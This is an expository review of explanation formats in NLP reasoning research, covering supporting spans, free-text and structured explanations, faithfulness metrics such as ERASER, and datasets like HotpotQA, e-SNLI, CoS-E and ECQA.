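# Forms of explanation for logical and commonsense reasoning

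## What is being explained, and in what forms

People can explain their answer to a reasoning question by pointing to a line of text, writing a sentence or two, listing the facts they relied on, or setting out a worked argument. Language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more text, can do all of these too. In research on reasoning, an explanation is a text, or a set of marks on a text, that accounts for a particular answer to a particular question. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have collected hundreds of thousands of explanations, mostly from crowd workers, and have trained models to produce their own. The form an explanation must take is called its explanation format, and it affects what a reader can check and what a writer can leave out.

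### Why the answer is right, and why the model gave it

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of explanation datasets, starts from a description of explaining as a three-place relation, in which someone explains something to someone. In the datasets reviewed, the "something" is an answer or a label, and the explanation addresses why the input gets that label. This can mean either why the answer is correct or why the model produced it.

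Suppose a model answers No to "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and explains that Aristotle died long before anyone built one. This is an adequate reason to believe the answer. But the model may have learned a shortcut in training: questions that pair an ancient name with a modern gadget nearly always have the answer No. If the shortcut produced the answer, the explanation about dates played no part in it. The shortcut would fail on an ancient device with a modern-sounding name, and a reader could not tell this from the explanation.

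Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation as support for the answer, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached that answer. The sentence about Aristotle's death is plausible but, in the imagined case, unfaithful. A faithful explanation in that case would be "The question has an ancient name and a gadget in it, and such questions usually get a No", which people would not find convincing.

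In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps a reader reach some goal, such as deciding when to rely on a model's verdict. Sun worries that persuasive but unfaithful explanations give people unwarranted confidence and hide the model's failures. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness uses a proxy.

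The order in which a model produces its answer and explanation also affects whether the explanation can influence the answer. Some of the systems Sun describes choose an answer first, then write an explanation from the question and the answer. That explanation cannot have influenced the answer, though it may still correctly describe what did. Other systems write the explanation first and infer the answer from it, so the explanation may influence the answer but is not guaranteed to. A chain of thought, the step-by-step text a language model writes before its answer, follows this second order.

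Entailment is the relation between premises and a conclusion that a reasonable reader would infer from them. e-SNLI is a collection of about 569,000 sentence pairs, each with a label (the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither) and an explanation from a crowd worker. One of its sentences is "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track". A reader will infer that a dog is running. Most readers will probably also infer that the dog is in a race, although it could be a practice run. Strict logical entailment allows no exceptions, so it includes only the first inference.

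A gold explanation is one that a person wrote or approved and that serves as the reference for training or scoring. For the same dog and the second sentence "A white race dog runs around his yard", the label is contradiction and the gold explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." The word "usually" shows that the explanation relies on an ordinary expectation about yards, even though the label sounds strict.

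The term "gold" also suggests more finality than it should. The explanation "The dog is at a racecourse, so it isn't at home" would do just as well as the reference, though the two share few words. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that a dataset with a single gold explanation can unfairly penalise a good model explanation for not matching it. They also point out that when several e-SNLI annotators explained the same pair, their wording overlapped little.

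### What researchers use explanations for

The review lists three uses of explanation data. The first is as an extra training signal. A film review labelled "negative" gives a model one bit to learn from, and marking the words "extraordinarily horrendous" also shows it which part of the text supports the label. The second is to teach models to explain their own predictions. The third is to score model-written explanations by how far they agree with human ones.

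Scoring by agreement measures only plausibility. The annotators were explaining the correct label, so their reasons are not evidence of what happened inside a model. Their reasons may also be poor evidence of why the label is correct. Dataset builders often ask people to explain labels someone else assigned, and an annotator who doubts the label can offer, in the review's words, "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". For some tasks, such as spotting deception, people may struggle to give useful explanations even after intensive training.

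### Highlights, free text and structured explanations

Wiegreffe and Marasović found 65 datasets and sorted them into three classes by format. Their tables have 24 entries for highlights, 27 for free text and 14 for structured explanations. e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, each appear twice because they contain both highlights and free text. All but one of the datasets are in English, and most of the work was a year or two old at the time.

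Highlights, also called supporting spans, are parts of the input that someone has marked as backing the answer, like "extraordinarily horrendous" above. They range from single words to whole paragraphs of a legal document. Because they are taken from the input, they cannot contain anything it lacks.

Free-text explanations are prose with no required structure, and they can include words and knowledge from outside the input. The sentence about race tracks and yards is an example, since neither of the two sentences it explains mentions where tracks usually are. According to the review, free text is more expressive and generally easier to read than highlights, but it can be vague or inconsistent, and its quality is hard to control.

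Structured explanations are harder to define. The review describes them as "not entirely free-form" although still in natural language, and says they have no one common definition. Their form varies by dataset. WorldTree, a set of elementary science questions, links an average of 6.3 facts per question into a graph through the words they share. QASC, also about science, uses chains of exactly two facts, and OpenBookQA uses a single fact. In another project, annotators wrote sentences but had to use phrases from the question and the passage, joined by a small set of connecting expressions. A single OpenBookQA fact and a WorldTree graph may have little in common except that both have a constrained form.

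Structured explanations also overlap with free text. *Structured Explanations*, a page on the review's companion website, lists COPA-SSE, a later dataset made of triples that each link two free-form phrases by a relation. According to a note on the page, this format is not very rigid and can also serve as free text. Conversely, the free-text explanations in e-SNLI largely follow 28 templates, such as "X is another form of Y". Wiegreffe and Marasović do not treat this as a defect, and they recommend observing how people naturally explain a task before collecting explanations, then adopting a structure if one emerges.

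Chain of thought does not appear in the 2021 scheme. Sun uses a different set of three forms: highlights, natural language explanations (free text) and chain of thought. Sun describes chain of thought as free-text in form but usually more structured than the other two. Researchers introduced it, unlike the other two, mainly to improve models' answers, and its use as an explanation was a by-product.

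### One question in six formats

The differences are easier to see when the question stays the same. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes/no questions whose wording does not reveal the steps needed to answer them. The paper contrasts its title question with "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?", which requires the same steps but spells them out. The title question doesn't mention time, so the person or model answering it has to think of comparing dates.

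The dataset page from the Allen Institute for AI shows one complete training entry, which asks whether sunlight can travel to the deepest part of the Black Sea. The entry contains two facts from the question's writer (the sea is at most 2,212 metres deep, and sunlight does not get below 1,000 metres), a decomposition into three smaller questions, and references to Wikipedia paragraphs that three annotators matched to the steps. The annotators chose the same paragraph for the sea's depth, but for sunlight, one chose a paragraph on the deep sea and the other two chose one on the photic zone. The entry has no separate fields for general rules, entailment trees or prose explanations. The page does show short prose explanations for a few sample questions, and these read much like a series of facts.

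For the Aristotle example, the paper gives a decomposition and evidence. Some of the facts come from *task168 strategyqa question decomposition*, a set of instructions and worked examples for writing such decompositions. The table marks everything else as an illustration.

| Format | Explanation of the answer "No" | Origin | What it brings out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting spans | "Aristotle (**384–322 BC**) was a philosopher…" and "The first laptop was… in **1980**" | Passages from Geva and colleagues; the bold marks are an illustration | Where in the source each date stands |
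| Free text | Aristotle died some 2,300 years before anyone built a laptop, so he cannot have used one. | Illustration | That the case is nowhere near close |
| Underlying facts | Aristotle died in 322 BC. The first laptop appeared in 1980. | First fact from *task168 strategyqa question decomposition*; second reworded from the evidence in Geva and colleagues | Each separate claim that could be false |
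| Commonsense rule | A person who died before a device appeared did not use it. | Illustration | Why the dates matter at all |
| Decomposition | 1. When did Aristotle live? 2. When was the laptop invented? 3. Is #2 before #1? | Geva and colleagues | What to look up, even before the answer is known |
| Entailment tree | (322 BC) + (1980) → Aristotle died before laptops appeared. That + the rule → Aristotle did not use a laptop. | Illustration | Which statements jointly support which conclusion |

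The supporting spans depend on someone having retrieved the two passages. The question alone has almost nothing to mark, since "Aristotle" and "laptop" give the topic but no reason. Even when the passages are available, neither states that people do not use things that appear after their death. Geva and colleagues give this kind of gap as a reason for going beyond text snippets, because reasoning can rest on things that the text does not state. They add that answering from relevant text does not show that a model reasons properly.

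The facts are short enough to check one at a time, but an error in the worked example of *task168 strategyqa question decomposition* was missed. The second fact is that the laptop "was invented in the 19th century", which is wrong by roughly a century, though the answer is still No. A prose explanation could easily have hidden the mistake, because "long before anyone built a laptop" is true on either date.

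The decomposition in the same example has a different fault. Its first question is when the laptop was invented, its second is when Aristotle died, and its last is "Is #2 before #1?" Aristotle died before the laptop was invented, so the last step gives Yes. But the correct answer to the original question is No, and the instructions require the two answers to match. The version in the paper ends with the same words but puts the question about Aristotle first and the one about the laptop second, so its last step checks whether the laptop came before Aristotle and gives No. A reader can find the error in the faulty steps by filling in the dates, but might well have missed it in a fluent paragraph built on them.

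A decomposition can also be logically sound but useless. To decide whether Aristotle used a laptop, Geva and colleagues consider asking what items he used and then whether a laptop is among them. They reject this plan as infeasible because nobody has a list of those items, and prefer one that needs only two dates.

Most people would never bother to state the commonsense rule. It also has exceptions in borderline cases, since an engineer who died a month before a product's launch may well have tried a prototype. These exceptions don't affect the conclusion about Aristotle, because the gap in his case is 2,300 years.

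An entailment tree has to include the rule, because every statement must follow from those directly beneath it. The two dates are leaves, and together they entail that Aristotle died before laptops appeared. The root, "Aristotle did not use a laptop", follows from that statement only if the rule is added as a third leaf. For the engineer, the same tree would need a fourth leaf, about prototypes, and someone would have to notice that it was missing.

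## Supporting spans

Supporting spans can take little extra effort to collect. An annotator who has read a film review closely enough to call it negative can easily mark a phrase that shows why. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) cites studies that found this for at least some tasks. ERASER is a benchmark, a shared set of data and scores for comparing systems. It combines seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for a label, and it introduced two scores for whether a model relied on a span. Researchers in 2026 were still adapting and debating both scores.

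### How annotators mark spans

The size of a supporting span depends on the task. In e-SNLI, a dataset of labelled sentence pairs, annotators marked single words, on average about five of the 21 in a pair. In FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against Wikipedia, annotators marked sentences. In Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, the spans are whole paragraphs.

Some supporting spans were originally collected for other purposes. MultiRC, a reading test, collected its marked sentences to check that each question needed more than one of them. For the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, crowd workers rated phrases from film reviews, and researchers later merged the phrases whose rating matched the review's label into highlights. Some annotators are told to mark words that support the label and others to mark words that are essential to it, and Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that people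 mark differently as a result.

Annotators for e-SNLI had to mark at least one word in the first sentence of an entailment pair and in each sentence of a contradiction pair. For a neutral pair, they could mark words only in the second sentence. People still differed in what they marked. DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and got 0.74 for e-SNLI and 0.62 for a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages.

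### How models produce spans

Most methods score each word's importance and highlight the highest-scoring words. The scores may come from attention weights, which control how a network mixes information between words, or from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's internal representation. Other methods delete or mask a word and measure how the output changes. LIME, a popular example, runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the outputs. With all of these methods, the original model can still use every word, so the highlight is an estimate of which words mattered.

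Lei and colleagues proposed a stricter design in 2016, in which one network selects words and a second predicts the label from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues treat such spans as faithful by construction, because the second network receives no other input. That guarantee doesn't cover the first network, which processes the whole text and could compute an answer, then select words that signal it to the second.

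One can also ask a large language model to identify the supporting sentences. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) includes a prompt for scoring each sentence between 0 and 1 as a supporting fact for a question, with needed sentences above 0.8 and unrelated ones below 0.2. These scores are judgements of relevance, like an annotator's, and may be unrelated to how the same model would answer the question.

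### Keeping the spans and removing them

Researchers usually want three things from a highlight. It should be compact, meaning short and coherent. It should have span sufficiency, meaning the marked words alone lead the model to the same prediction as the full text. It may also need to be comprehensive, marking all the evidence in the text.

ERASER turns the last two into subtractions. Take the label that the model predicts for the full text, and write p for the probability it gives that label:

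sufficiency score = p(full text) − p(spans alone)

comprehensiveness score = p(full text) − p(text without the spans)

Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for a whole review, 0.85 for the marked words alone, and 0.30 for the review without them. The sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and the comprehensiveness score is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Both are good results. The sufficiency score is easy to misread because a *low* score means that the marked words suffice.

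If a positive review contains the word "great" twice and only one is marked, the model might give 0.90 for the full text, 0.88 for the marked word alone and 0.89 for the text without that word. Comprehensiveness drops to 0.01, even though the marked word is a good reason. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that a valid highlight has to be sufficient but needn't be comprehensive, and that researchers ask for comprehensiveness because it makes faithfulness measurable.

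For methods that rank words instead of choosing a fixed set, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the results. They also score random rankings for comparison. On Evidence Inference, a set of clinical trial reports, the attention ranking agreed with the experts' marks far better than any other, scoring 0.506 against 0.014 for a random ranking. Yet removing its top words barely changed the model's confidence (a comprehensiveness score of −0.002), so the model's prediction apparently didn't depend on the words that looked right to people.

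Human highlights don't do especially well on these tests either. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested them with several models on six datasets, reversing the sufficiency score so that 1 is best. On five of the six datasets, the human spans received lower sufficiency scores with RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than with two much simpler models. Sometimes the annotator had left out necessary text. For a FEVER claim about the release year of the album *No Way Out*, the marked text omits the album's title and scored only 0.005. In other cases the model hadn't learned what the annotator took for granted.

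### The trouble with texts that have holes in them

Both scores depend on running the model on text that nobody would write, such as "Gorgeous seductive" in place of a full film review. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The prediction of a model trained on whole reviews may change as much because the input is strange as because evidence is missing.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, credit Hooker and colleagues with the most concrete earlier version of this objection, that nobody can tell whether the model's performance fell because information was missing or because the input looked odd. They find this version not quite strong enough, arguing that for one particular trained model, replacing the words unambiguously caused the prediction to change.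 Their own objection is about what the importance score reflects. For example, a model might learn to label single words as positive or negative, and a test might replace each word with a blank symbol that did not appear in training. Every test input then becomes the same blank. The model's confidence on that blank comes from accidents such as its random starting weights, yet every word's importance score depends on it.

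Their remedy is to train the model on shortened texts as well as whole ones. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with words removed. It also changed the scores a great deal. On the yes/no questions, the best highlights found by random search scored 55.8 out of 100 for comprehensiveness with ordinary models and 31.6 with the retrained ones. Much of the original score seems to have come from the shortened texts being unlike those the ordinary models were trained on.

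Retraining is fine for someone building a model, but it doesn't help explain a model already in use, because the retrained model is a different one. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and tests the highlight in two ways, by deleting the unmarked words and by replacing them with words from other texts. Each test compares the highlight with 50 random sets of words of the same size. In the paper's worked example, the highlight "gorgeous" and "seductive" beats 92% of the random sets under deletion and 68% under replacement.

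Across seven fairly small language models, the choice between deleting and replacing words sometimes changed whether the highlights beat random words. For one Llama model on e-SNLI, attention highlights beat random words 86.4% of the time under deletion but 42.6% under replacement. For a Qwen model on the same data, both figures were about 77%, which is much better evidence that the highlights are meaningful. In 18 of 56 English set-ups that used deletion, the highlights did worse than random words, mostly because gradient methods had picked words like "a" at the start of the sentence. Basu and Chakraborty also found no correlation between passing their test and matching human highlights, though with about 400 examples per model they can't rule out a weak one.

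*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes another repair, which blanks out part of each word's internal representation in proportion to its importance, so that no word disappears entirely. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds a correction for how much information each method leaves in. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets the strictest condition, accepting a test only if the model's training covered the altered inputs.

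A developer can also inflate the score deliberately. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), a wrapper that treats shortened texts differently from whole ones raised the comprehensiveness of attention highlights on Evidence Inference from 0.13 to 0.61, and that of randomly chosen highlights from 0.05 to 0.65, while accuracy on whole texts stayed the same. So a good ERASER score on its own is weak evidence of faithfulness. The evidence is stronger when random spans of the same length score clearly worse and a second way of removing words gives the same result.

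### HotpotQA and its marked sentences

The best-known spans in research on reasoning come from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a set of 112,779 questions meant to require reading more than one paragraph. Crowd workers were shown the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and asked to write a question that needed both, answer it, and select the sentences that determine the answer. The paper calls these sentences "supporting facts". About three quarters of the questions depend on a bridge, a person or thing that connects the two articles. The rest compare two things of the same kind, such as two basketball players.

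One bridge question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the release of the album "Apple". The answer is Malfunkshun. The worker marked two sentences in an article about Malfunkshun's only album and three in the article on Mother Love Bone. A reader can reconstruct the reasoning from these sentences, because the Mother Love Bone article identifies the dead singer as Andrew Wood and the album article names Wood as Malfunkshun's lead singer. But the dataset records only an unordered set of sentence numbers (1, 2, 4, 6 and 7), with no links between them. The album article alone is almost enough to answer the question, since it mentions a singer "later of Mother Love Bone" who had died.

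In the usual version of the task, the model receives the two original paragraphs shuffled together with eight distractors, which a search program picked because they share words with the question. It must return an answer and a set of supporting sentences. Scoring uses precision (P, how much of what the model returned is right), recall (R, how much of the reference it found) and F1, which combines the two as 2PR / (P + R).

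If a model picks four sentences for the Malfunkshun question and three are among the five marked, its precision is 0.75, its recall 0.60 and its F1 0.67. If it answers "band Malfunkshun", one of its two words is right, so the answer's precision is 0.50 and its recall is 1. The joint score is the F1 of the product of the two precisions (0.375) and the product of the two recalls (0.60), which is 0.46 here, so a system with good answers but poor evidence can't get a high joint score.

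The first baseline model reached an F1 of 59.0 for answers, 66.6 for sentences and 41.4 jointly. To measure human performance, Yang and colleagues had new crowd workers redo 1,000 questions and compared the original workers' responses with theirs. Joint F1 was 82.6, but the answer and the full set of sentences both matched exactly for only 52% of questions. The workers agreed less about sentences than about answers, and Yang and colleagues suggest that choosing sentences may be more subjective.

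### Answering without joining the sentences

Yang and colleagues inspected 100 questions and judged that one paragraph was enough to answer about 6% of them, but within a year that estimate looked far too low.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a system that cannot combine paragraphs because it reads each of the ten separately. For each paragraph, it used BERT, a language model from 2018, to propose an answer and estimate how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then returned the answer from the paragraph it judged least likely to lack one. Its F1 was 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the public leaderboard at the time. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese reserve protects. It was meant to require two steps, identifying the animal (the bonobo) and then finding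 its former name. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a system can find the answer with little information about the reserve.

People can take the same shortcut. On a sample of 200 bridge questions, graduate students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4, and others who saw only nine, with one of the two essential paragraphs withheld, scored 82.1. Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and found that 27 required both paragraphs. In 35, the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo example. Another 26 contained more conditions than were needed to find the answer. The shortcut worked less well on comparison questions, and on those that clearly required both paragraphs the system did little better than chance. Harder distractors cut the system's overall score to 46.8, but retraining on them raised it to 60.1.

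In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested a model that scored each sentence without seeing any other. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of questions, compared with 5.4% for random picks. One question asks about the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company. It is meant to require linking the family to the Oberoi Group, then the group to Delhi. But the sentence about Delhi contains the words "hotel company" and "head office", so matching words is enough. The 57.2% figure probably somewhat overstates how many questions the model could answer, since finding the right sentence is easier than finding the answer in it.

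Results like these prove that a shortcut exists, but not whether an ordinary model, given the full input, uses it. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* by running a model twice on each question, each time with a different one of the two essential paragraphs removed. They then combined the two outputs crudely, keeping the more confident answer and pooling the selected sentences. If the combined output was still correct, the model had not needed the two paragraphs together. They call this disconnected reasoning. XLNet, a strong model at the time, had an answer F1 of 71.9, but only 17.5 of those points were evidence that it joined facts. A much simpler model had about as many such points.

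When Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on these halved inputs, it recovered the marked sentences with an F1 of 75.7 without ever seeing both essential paragraphs at once. A model can therefore return the right answer and the right sentences without having connected those sentences. However, the test wrongly penalizes a model that properly connects a paragraph with information it had already learned. Trivedi and colleagues also made a harder version of the dataset, in which the model must detect when an essential paragraph is missing, and the answer score achievable through disconnected reasoning fell from 59.8 to 40.7.

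These numbers come from older models and don't measure what a 2026 model can do. But the questions haven't changed, and a high score on the original HotpotQA still doesn't distinguish a model that combines the sentences from one that uses a shortcut.

### Evidence and citations from current models

Recent work still finds a gap between answering questions and locating the evidence. On *XHotpotQA* (2026), which spreads HotpotQA-style questions across languages, the best pipeline scored 51.6 for answers and 40.5 for answers and evidence jointly. Part of the gap may come from incomplete annotation. The paper acknowledges that its marked sentences aren't exhaustive, so a system may lose points for finding another correct chain of evidence. It suggests accepting alternative evidence after review, or checking whether the chosen sentences entail the answer.

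A model can also get better at answering questions while getting worse at identifying the supporting sentences. *Compiled Memory* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a model's instructions from experience, which its developers tried with OpenAI's GPT-4o on HotpotQA. An early version, which learned only from how the model reached its answers, raised answer scores but lowered sentence scores. The developers had to specify explicitly that this did not count as an improvement.

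Outside benchmarks, most people see supporting spans as citations. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) tested models that cite both a document and an exact snippet. The models were much better at naming a relevant document than at finding the relevant passage in it. Citations can also be added after the answer is written by attaching the passage most similar to each claim, but that passage does not always support the claim.

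Even a correct citation doesn't show that the model used the source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model could cite a source because a name in it matches the question, without drawing on its content. *ProvenAI* (2026) separately scores whether the answer is right, whether the cited titles match the reference, and whether removing a source changes the answer or the citations. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) has models end with a line listing the supplied pieces they relied on, then compares the list with each piece's measured influence. It counts leaving out an influential piece as an omission and listing one that had no influence as a false attribution.

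Deletion tests have become harder to interpret with these models because the models have learned so many facts in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts ERASER's scores to generated text and finds a limit on comprehensiveness for every method it tests, since a model can fill in plausible text from memory once the evidence is removed. A small drop may mean that the spans were irrelevant, or equally that the model used them but could have produced the fact without them.

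### What marks on a text cannot express

As the Malfunkshun example showed, marks don't record how the pieces combine. Sun gives a smaller case from fact-checking, where the top-scoring words are "Rodney", "California" and "USA". The evidence supports the claim because both refer to the same Rodney, which a list of words doesn't show. Some newer methods therefore score pairs of words or spans. A pair shows that two things matter together, but a reader still has to work out whether they match, conflict or are cause and effect. R4C, a later dataset, adds written chains of facts to HotpotQA questions.

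Highlights also can't supply knowledge from outside the text, as the Aristotle question showed. In one e-SNLI pair, a man "sits on a couch" in the first sentence and is "laying down on the couch" in the second. The annotator marked "sits" and "laying", which is the best possible highlight for this pair. But the pair doesn't include the fact that a person who is sitting isn't lying down. Readers supply that fact without noticing, but the model in Carton and colleagues' test evidently didn't, and the highlight scored 0.002 out of 1 for sufficiency.

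Some labels depend on missing information. In another e-SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a shirtless man in white shorts, and the second describes a man in white shorts running on the sidewalk. The label is neutral because the first sentence doesn't describe what the man is doing. An annotator can mark "running on the sidewalk", but those words alone don't make the pair neutral, since with a different first sentence the label could be entailment or contradiction.

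Comments without a personal attack are the extreme case. Carton and colleagues used a set of Wikipedia comments in which annotators had to mark every attack, so the correct highlight for a harmless comment is empty. The model they tested predicts "no attack" by default, even when it receives no text. As a result, the near-empty highlight for the comment "makes sense. have a good one." got an almost perfect sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of 0. Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring every highlight against the model's output for an empty text, and harmless comments then score barely above zero.

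The correction fixes the score but doesn't give the annotator anything better to mark. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise dataset builders to ask first whether marking spans can explain a label. They think it can't for neutral pairs, which need a written sentence such as "The man may be standing still."

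## Free-text explanations

Besides bringing in outside knowledge, a written explanation can state how two words are connected. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a highlight containing the words "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors". These words alone don't show whether a model has learned that a woman is a person or, wrongly, that a person is a woman, or whether it has connected "mountain" with "outdoors" at all. The explanation "A woman is a person and a mountain is outdoors" states both connections.

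A free-text explanation can also include reasons against an alternative. This matters for multiple-choice questions, where a reason for the right option often supports a wrong one too.

Camburu and colleagues preferred prose to a formal language partly because crowd workers can write it and users can read it without special training. But software can't easily check whether a sentence gives a good reason, so dataset builders have had to rely on rules about length, copying and wording.

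### How workers explained e-SNLI pairs

The e-SNLI workers saw two sentences and the correct label. They highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of those words with the same spelling. The explanation also had to include words they hadn't highlighted, because Camburu and colleagues thought a correct explanation needs to connect the key words. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the first sentence and walks away empty-handed in the second. The explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

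For entailment, workers had to justify every part of the second sentence that wasn't in the first, but for the other two labels, one good reason was enough. Explanations also had to make sense on their own, so Camburu and colleagues preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women." Wiegreffe and Marasović warn against requiring explanations in general to be self-contained. A reader who can see both sentences would understand the second explanation.

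In all, 6,325 workers wrote one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 explanations by hand, giving partial credit for incomplete ones. The error rate was about 20% for entailment pairs, 9% for contradictions and 7% for neutral pairs. Entailment was harder partly because workers often gave only one of several reasons. In many entailment pairs, the second sentence was also mostly a shortened copy of the first, and workers repeated it.

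Camburu and colleagues measured the overlap in annotators' wording using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. The third explanation for each test pair scored only 22.5 against the other two. A model that chose a label and then explained it scored 22.4, about the same as the annotators, but only about 35% of its explanations for correctly labelled pairs were correct. Another model scored 27.6, higher than the annotators, with 64% correct. BLEU evidently can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones here. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), researchers instead pick 50 to 100 gold explanations at random and compare them with the model's by hand. Samples that small can't reliably separate two systems that are a few points apart.

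Explanations have a clear advantage over labels because a model is much less likely to get them right through a shortcut. When given only the second sentence of each pair, one model predicted 66 of 100 labels correctly, while a similar model's explanations scored below 7 out of 100.

### CoS-E and the value of outside knowledge

*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) presents CoS-E, a set of explanations for CommonsenseQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Workers saw the correct option and were asked why it was the most appropriate answer. They highlighted words in the question, then wrote at least four words of explanation. One question is about why people couldn't understand a man after he got drunk. The answer is "slurred speech", and the explanation is "People who are drunk have difficulty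 speaking." The first version covers 8,560 questions with three options each, and the second covers 10,962 questions with five. Each question has one explanation.

CoS-E has both highlights and prose, so Rajani and colleagues could compare how much each helped BERT choose the right option. BERT's input always included the options, and the table shows what else it included.

| Other input to BERT | Correct answers (%) |
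|---|---|
| Question | 63.8 |
| Highlighted words | 53.0 |
| Question and highlighted words | 70.0 |
| Prose explanation | 84.5 |
| Question and prose explanation | 89.8 |
| Question and prose, using only explanations that share no word with any option | 67.6 |

Adding free-text explanations to the question produced a gain of 26 points, but much of it probably came from revealing the answer rather than from adding knowledge that the question lacks. The writers knew the answer, and 58% of their explanations contain it. With explanations that share no word with any answer option, the gain falls to about 4 points. This may understate what explanations add, since only 23% of them met that condition.

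The second version also contains a lot of junk. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that "rivers flow trough valleys" [sic] is the explanation for 529 different questions, probably because one worker kept pasting it. "Health complications" appears 134 times, and variants of "this word is the most relevant" appear 522 times. Together these make up about 11% of the dataset. The sentence about rivers has four words, the minimum the software required, but "health complications" has only two and shouldn't have passed. For a question about what a little girl thought boys had, the answer is "cooties" and the explanation is "american horror comedy film directed", which looks like a fragment of an encyclopedia entry on the film *Cooties*.

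### ECQA's reasons for and against

Aggarwal and colleagues released ECQA in 2021, with new explanations for the same 10,962 questions. An explanation had to contain the commonsense knowledge needed for the answer, support the right option, refute the wrong ones, avoid redundancy, and read as coherent prose. Annotators wrote short separate statements for the right option and against the wrong ones, along with an explanation in continuous prose.

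One question asks where a frisbee in play is likely to be: outside, in a park, on a roof, in a tree or in the air. The answer is "air". The supporting statement describes a frisbee as a plastic disc designed to skim through the air. The annotator rejected "outside" and "park" because a frisbee can be there even when nobody is playing, and "roof" and "tree" because a frisbee can end up there after play. CoS-E's explanation for the same question is "A frisbee floats on air."

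The CoS-E sentence supports the answer but doesn't explain why "outside" is wrong. A frisbee in play is usually outside, and often in a park, so those options aren't false, only less specific to a frisbee in play. Unlike the CoS-E sentence, the ECQA statements make this standard explicit, so a reader can disagree with it and might reasonably object that a park is a perfectly good answer to "where".

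With one statement per option, a reader can quickly see whether any option is missing. The prose includes a conclusion that is not in any single statement: because the disc is designed for skimming through the air, it is most likely to be there while in play.

Flowing prose can also be used to rule out several options at once. For a question about monkeys in the wild, the ECQA explanation is that monkeys live wild in Thailand and that none of the other four options is a wild place. This saves words if the objection applies equally to all four, but the reader has to check each one. The CoS-E text for this question is just "thailand - Wikipedia".

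ECQA's explanations still nearly always reveal the answer, because they rule out the other options and explain why. This is fine for a reader who already has the answer, but it makes a model's accuracy with these explanations a poor measure of its own reasoning.

### Are templates a fault?

Both e-SNLI and CoS-E rejected explanations that looked like filled-in templates. For e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues listed 56 templates, such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]". Software flagged any explanation fewer than ten edits from a template, and workers rewrote the flagged explanations, which made up 11% of the dataset. *NILE* (2020), a later system trained on e-SNLI, dropped any training example whose explanation contained either input sentence in full.

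There is a strong case against templates such as "Just because… doesn't mean…". Anyone who knows that a sentence pair is neutral can fill this one in without understanding either sentence, so the result only restates the label.

But the rewritten dataset still contains many templates. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, listed the 28 most common, including "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradictions. They described these patterns as a natural consequence of the task rather than something they had asked for. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite this to support their advice to adopt a form that people use naturally.

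"X implies Y" and "Just because X doesn't mean Y" appear on both lists, as grounds for rejection in 2018 and as natural patterns in 2019. The difference is in the words that fill the template. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" makes a claim about the world that a reader can judge, but a template filled with two whole sentences makes no claim beyond the label. Some explanations fall in between, such as one of the paper's own examples, "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." This explanation repeats everything in the first sentence except the man's orange vest and doesn't explain why leaning over a truck means touching it.

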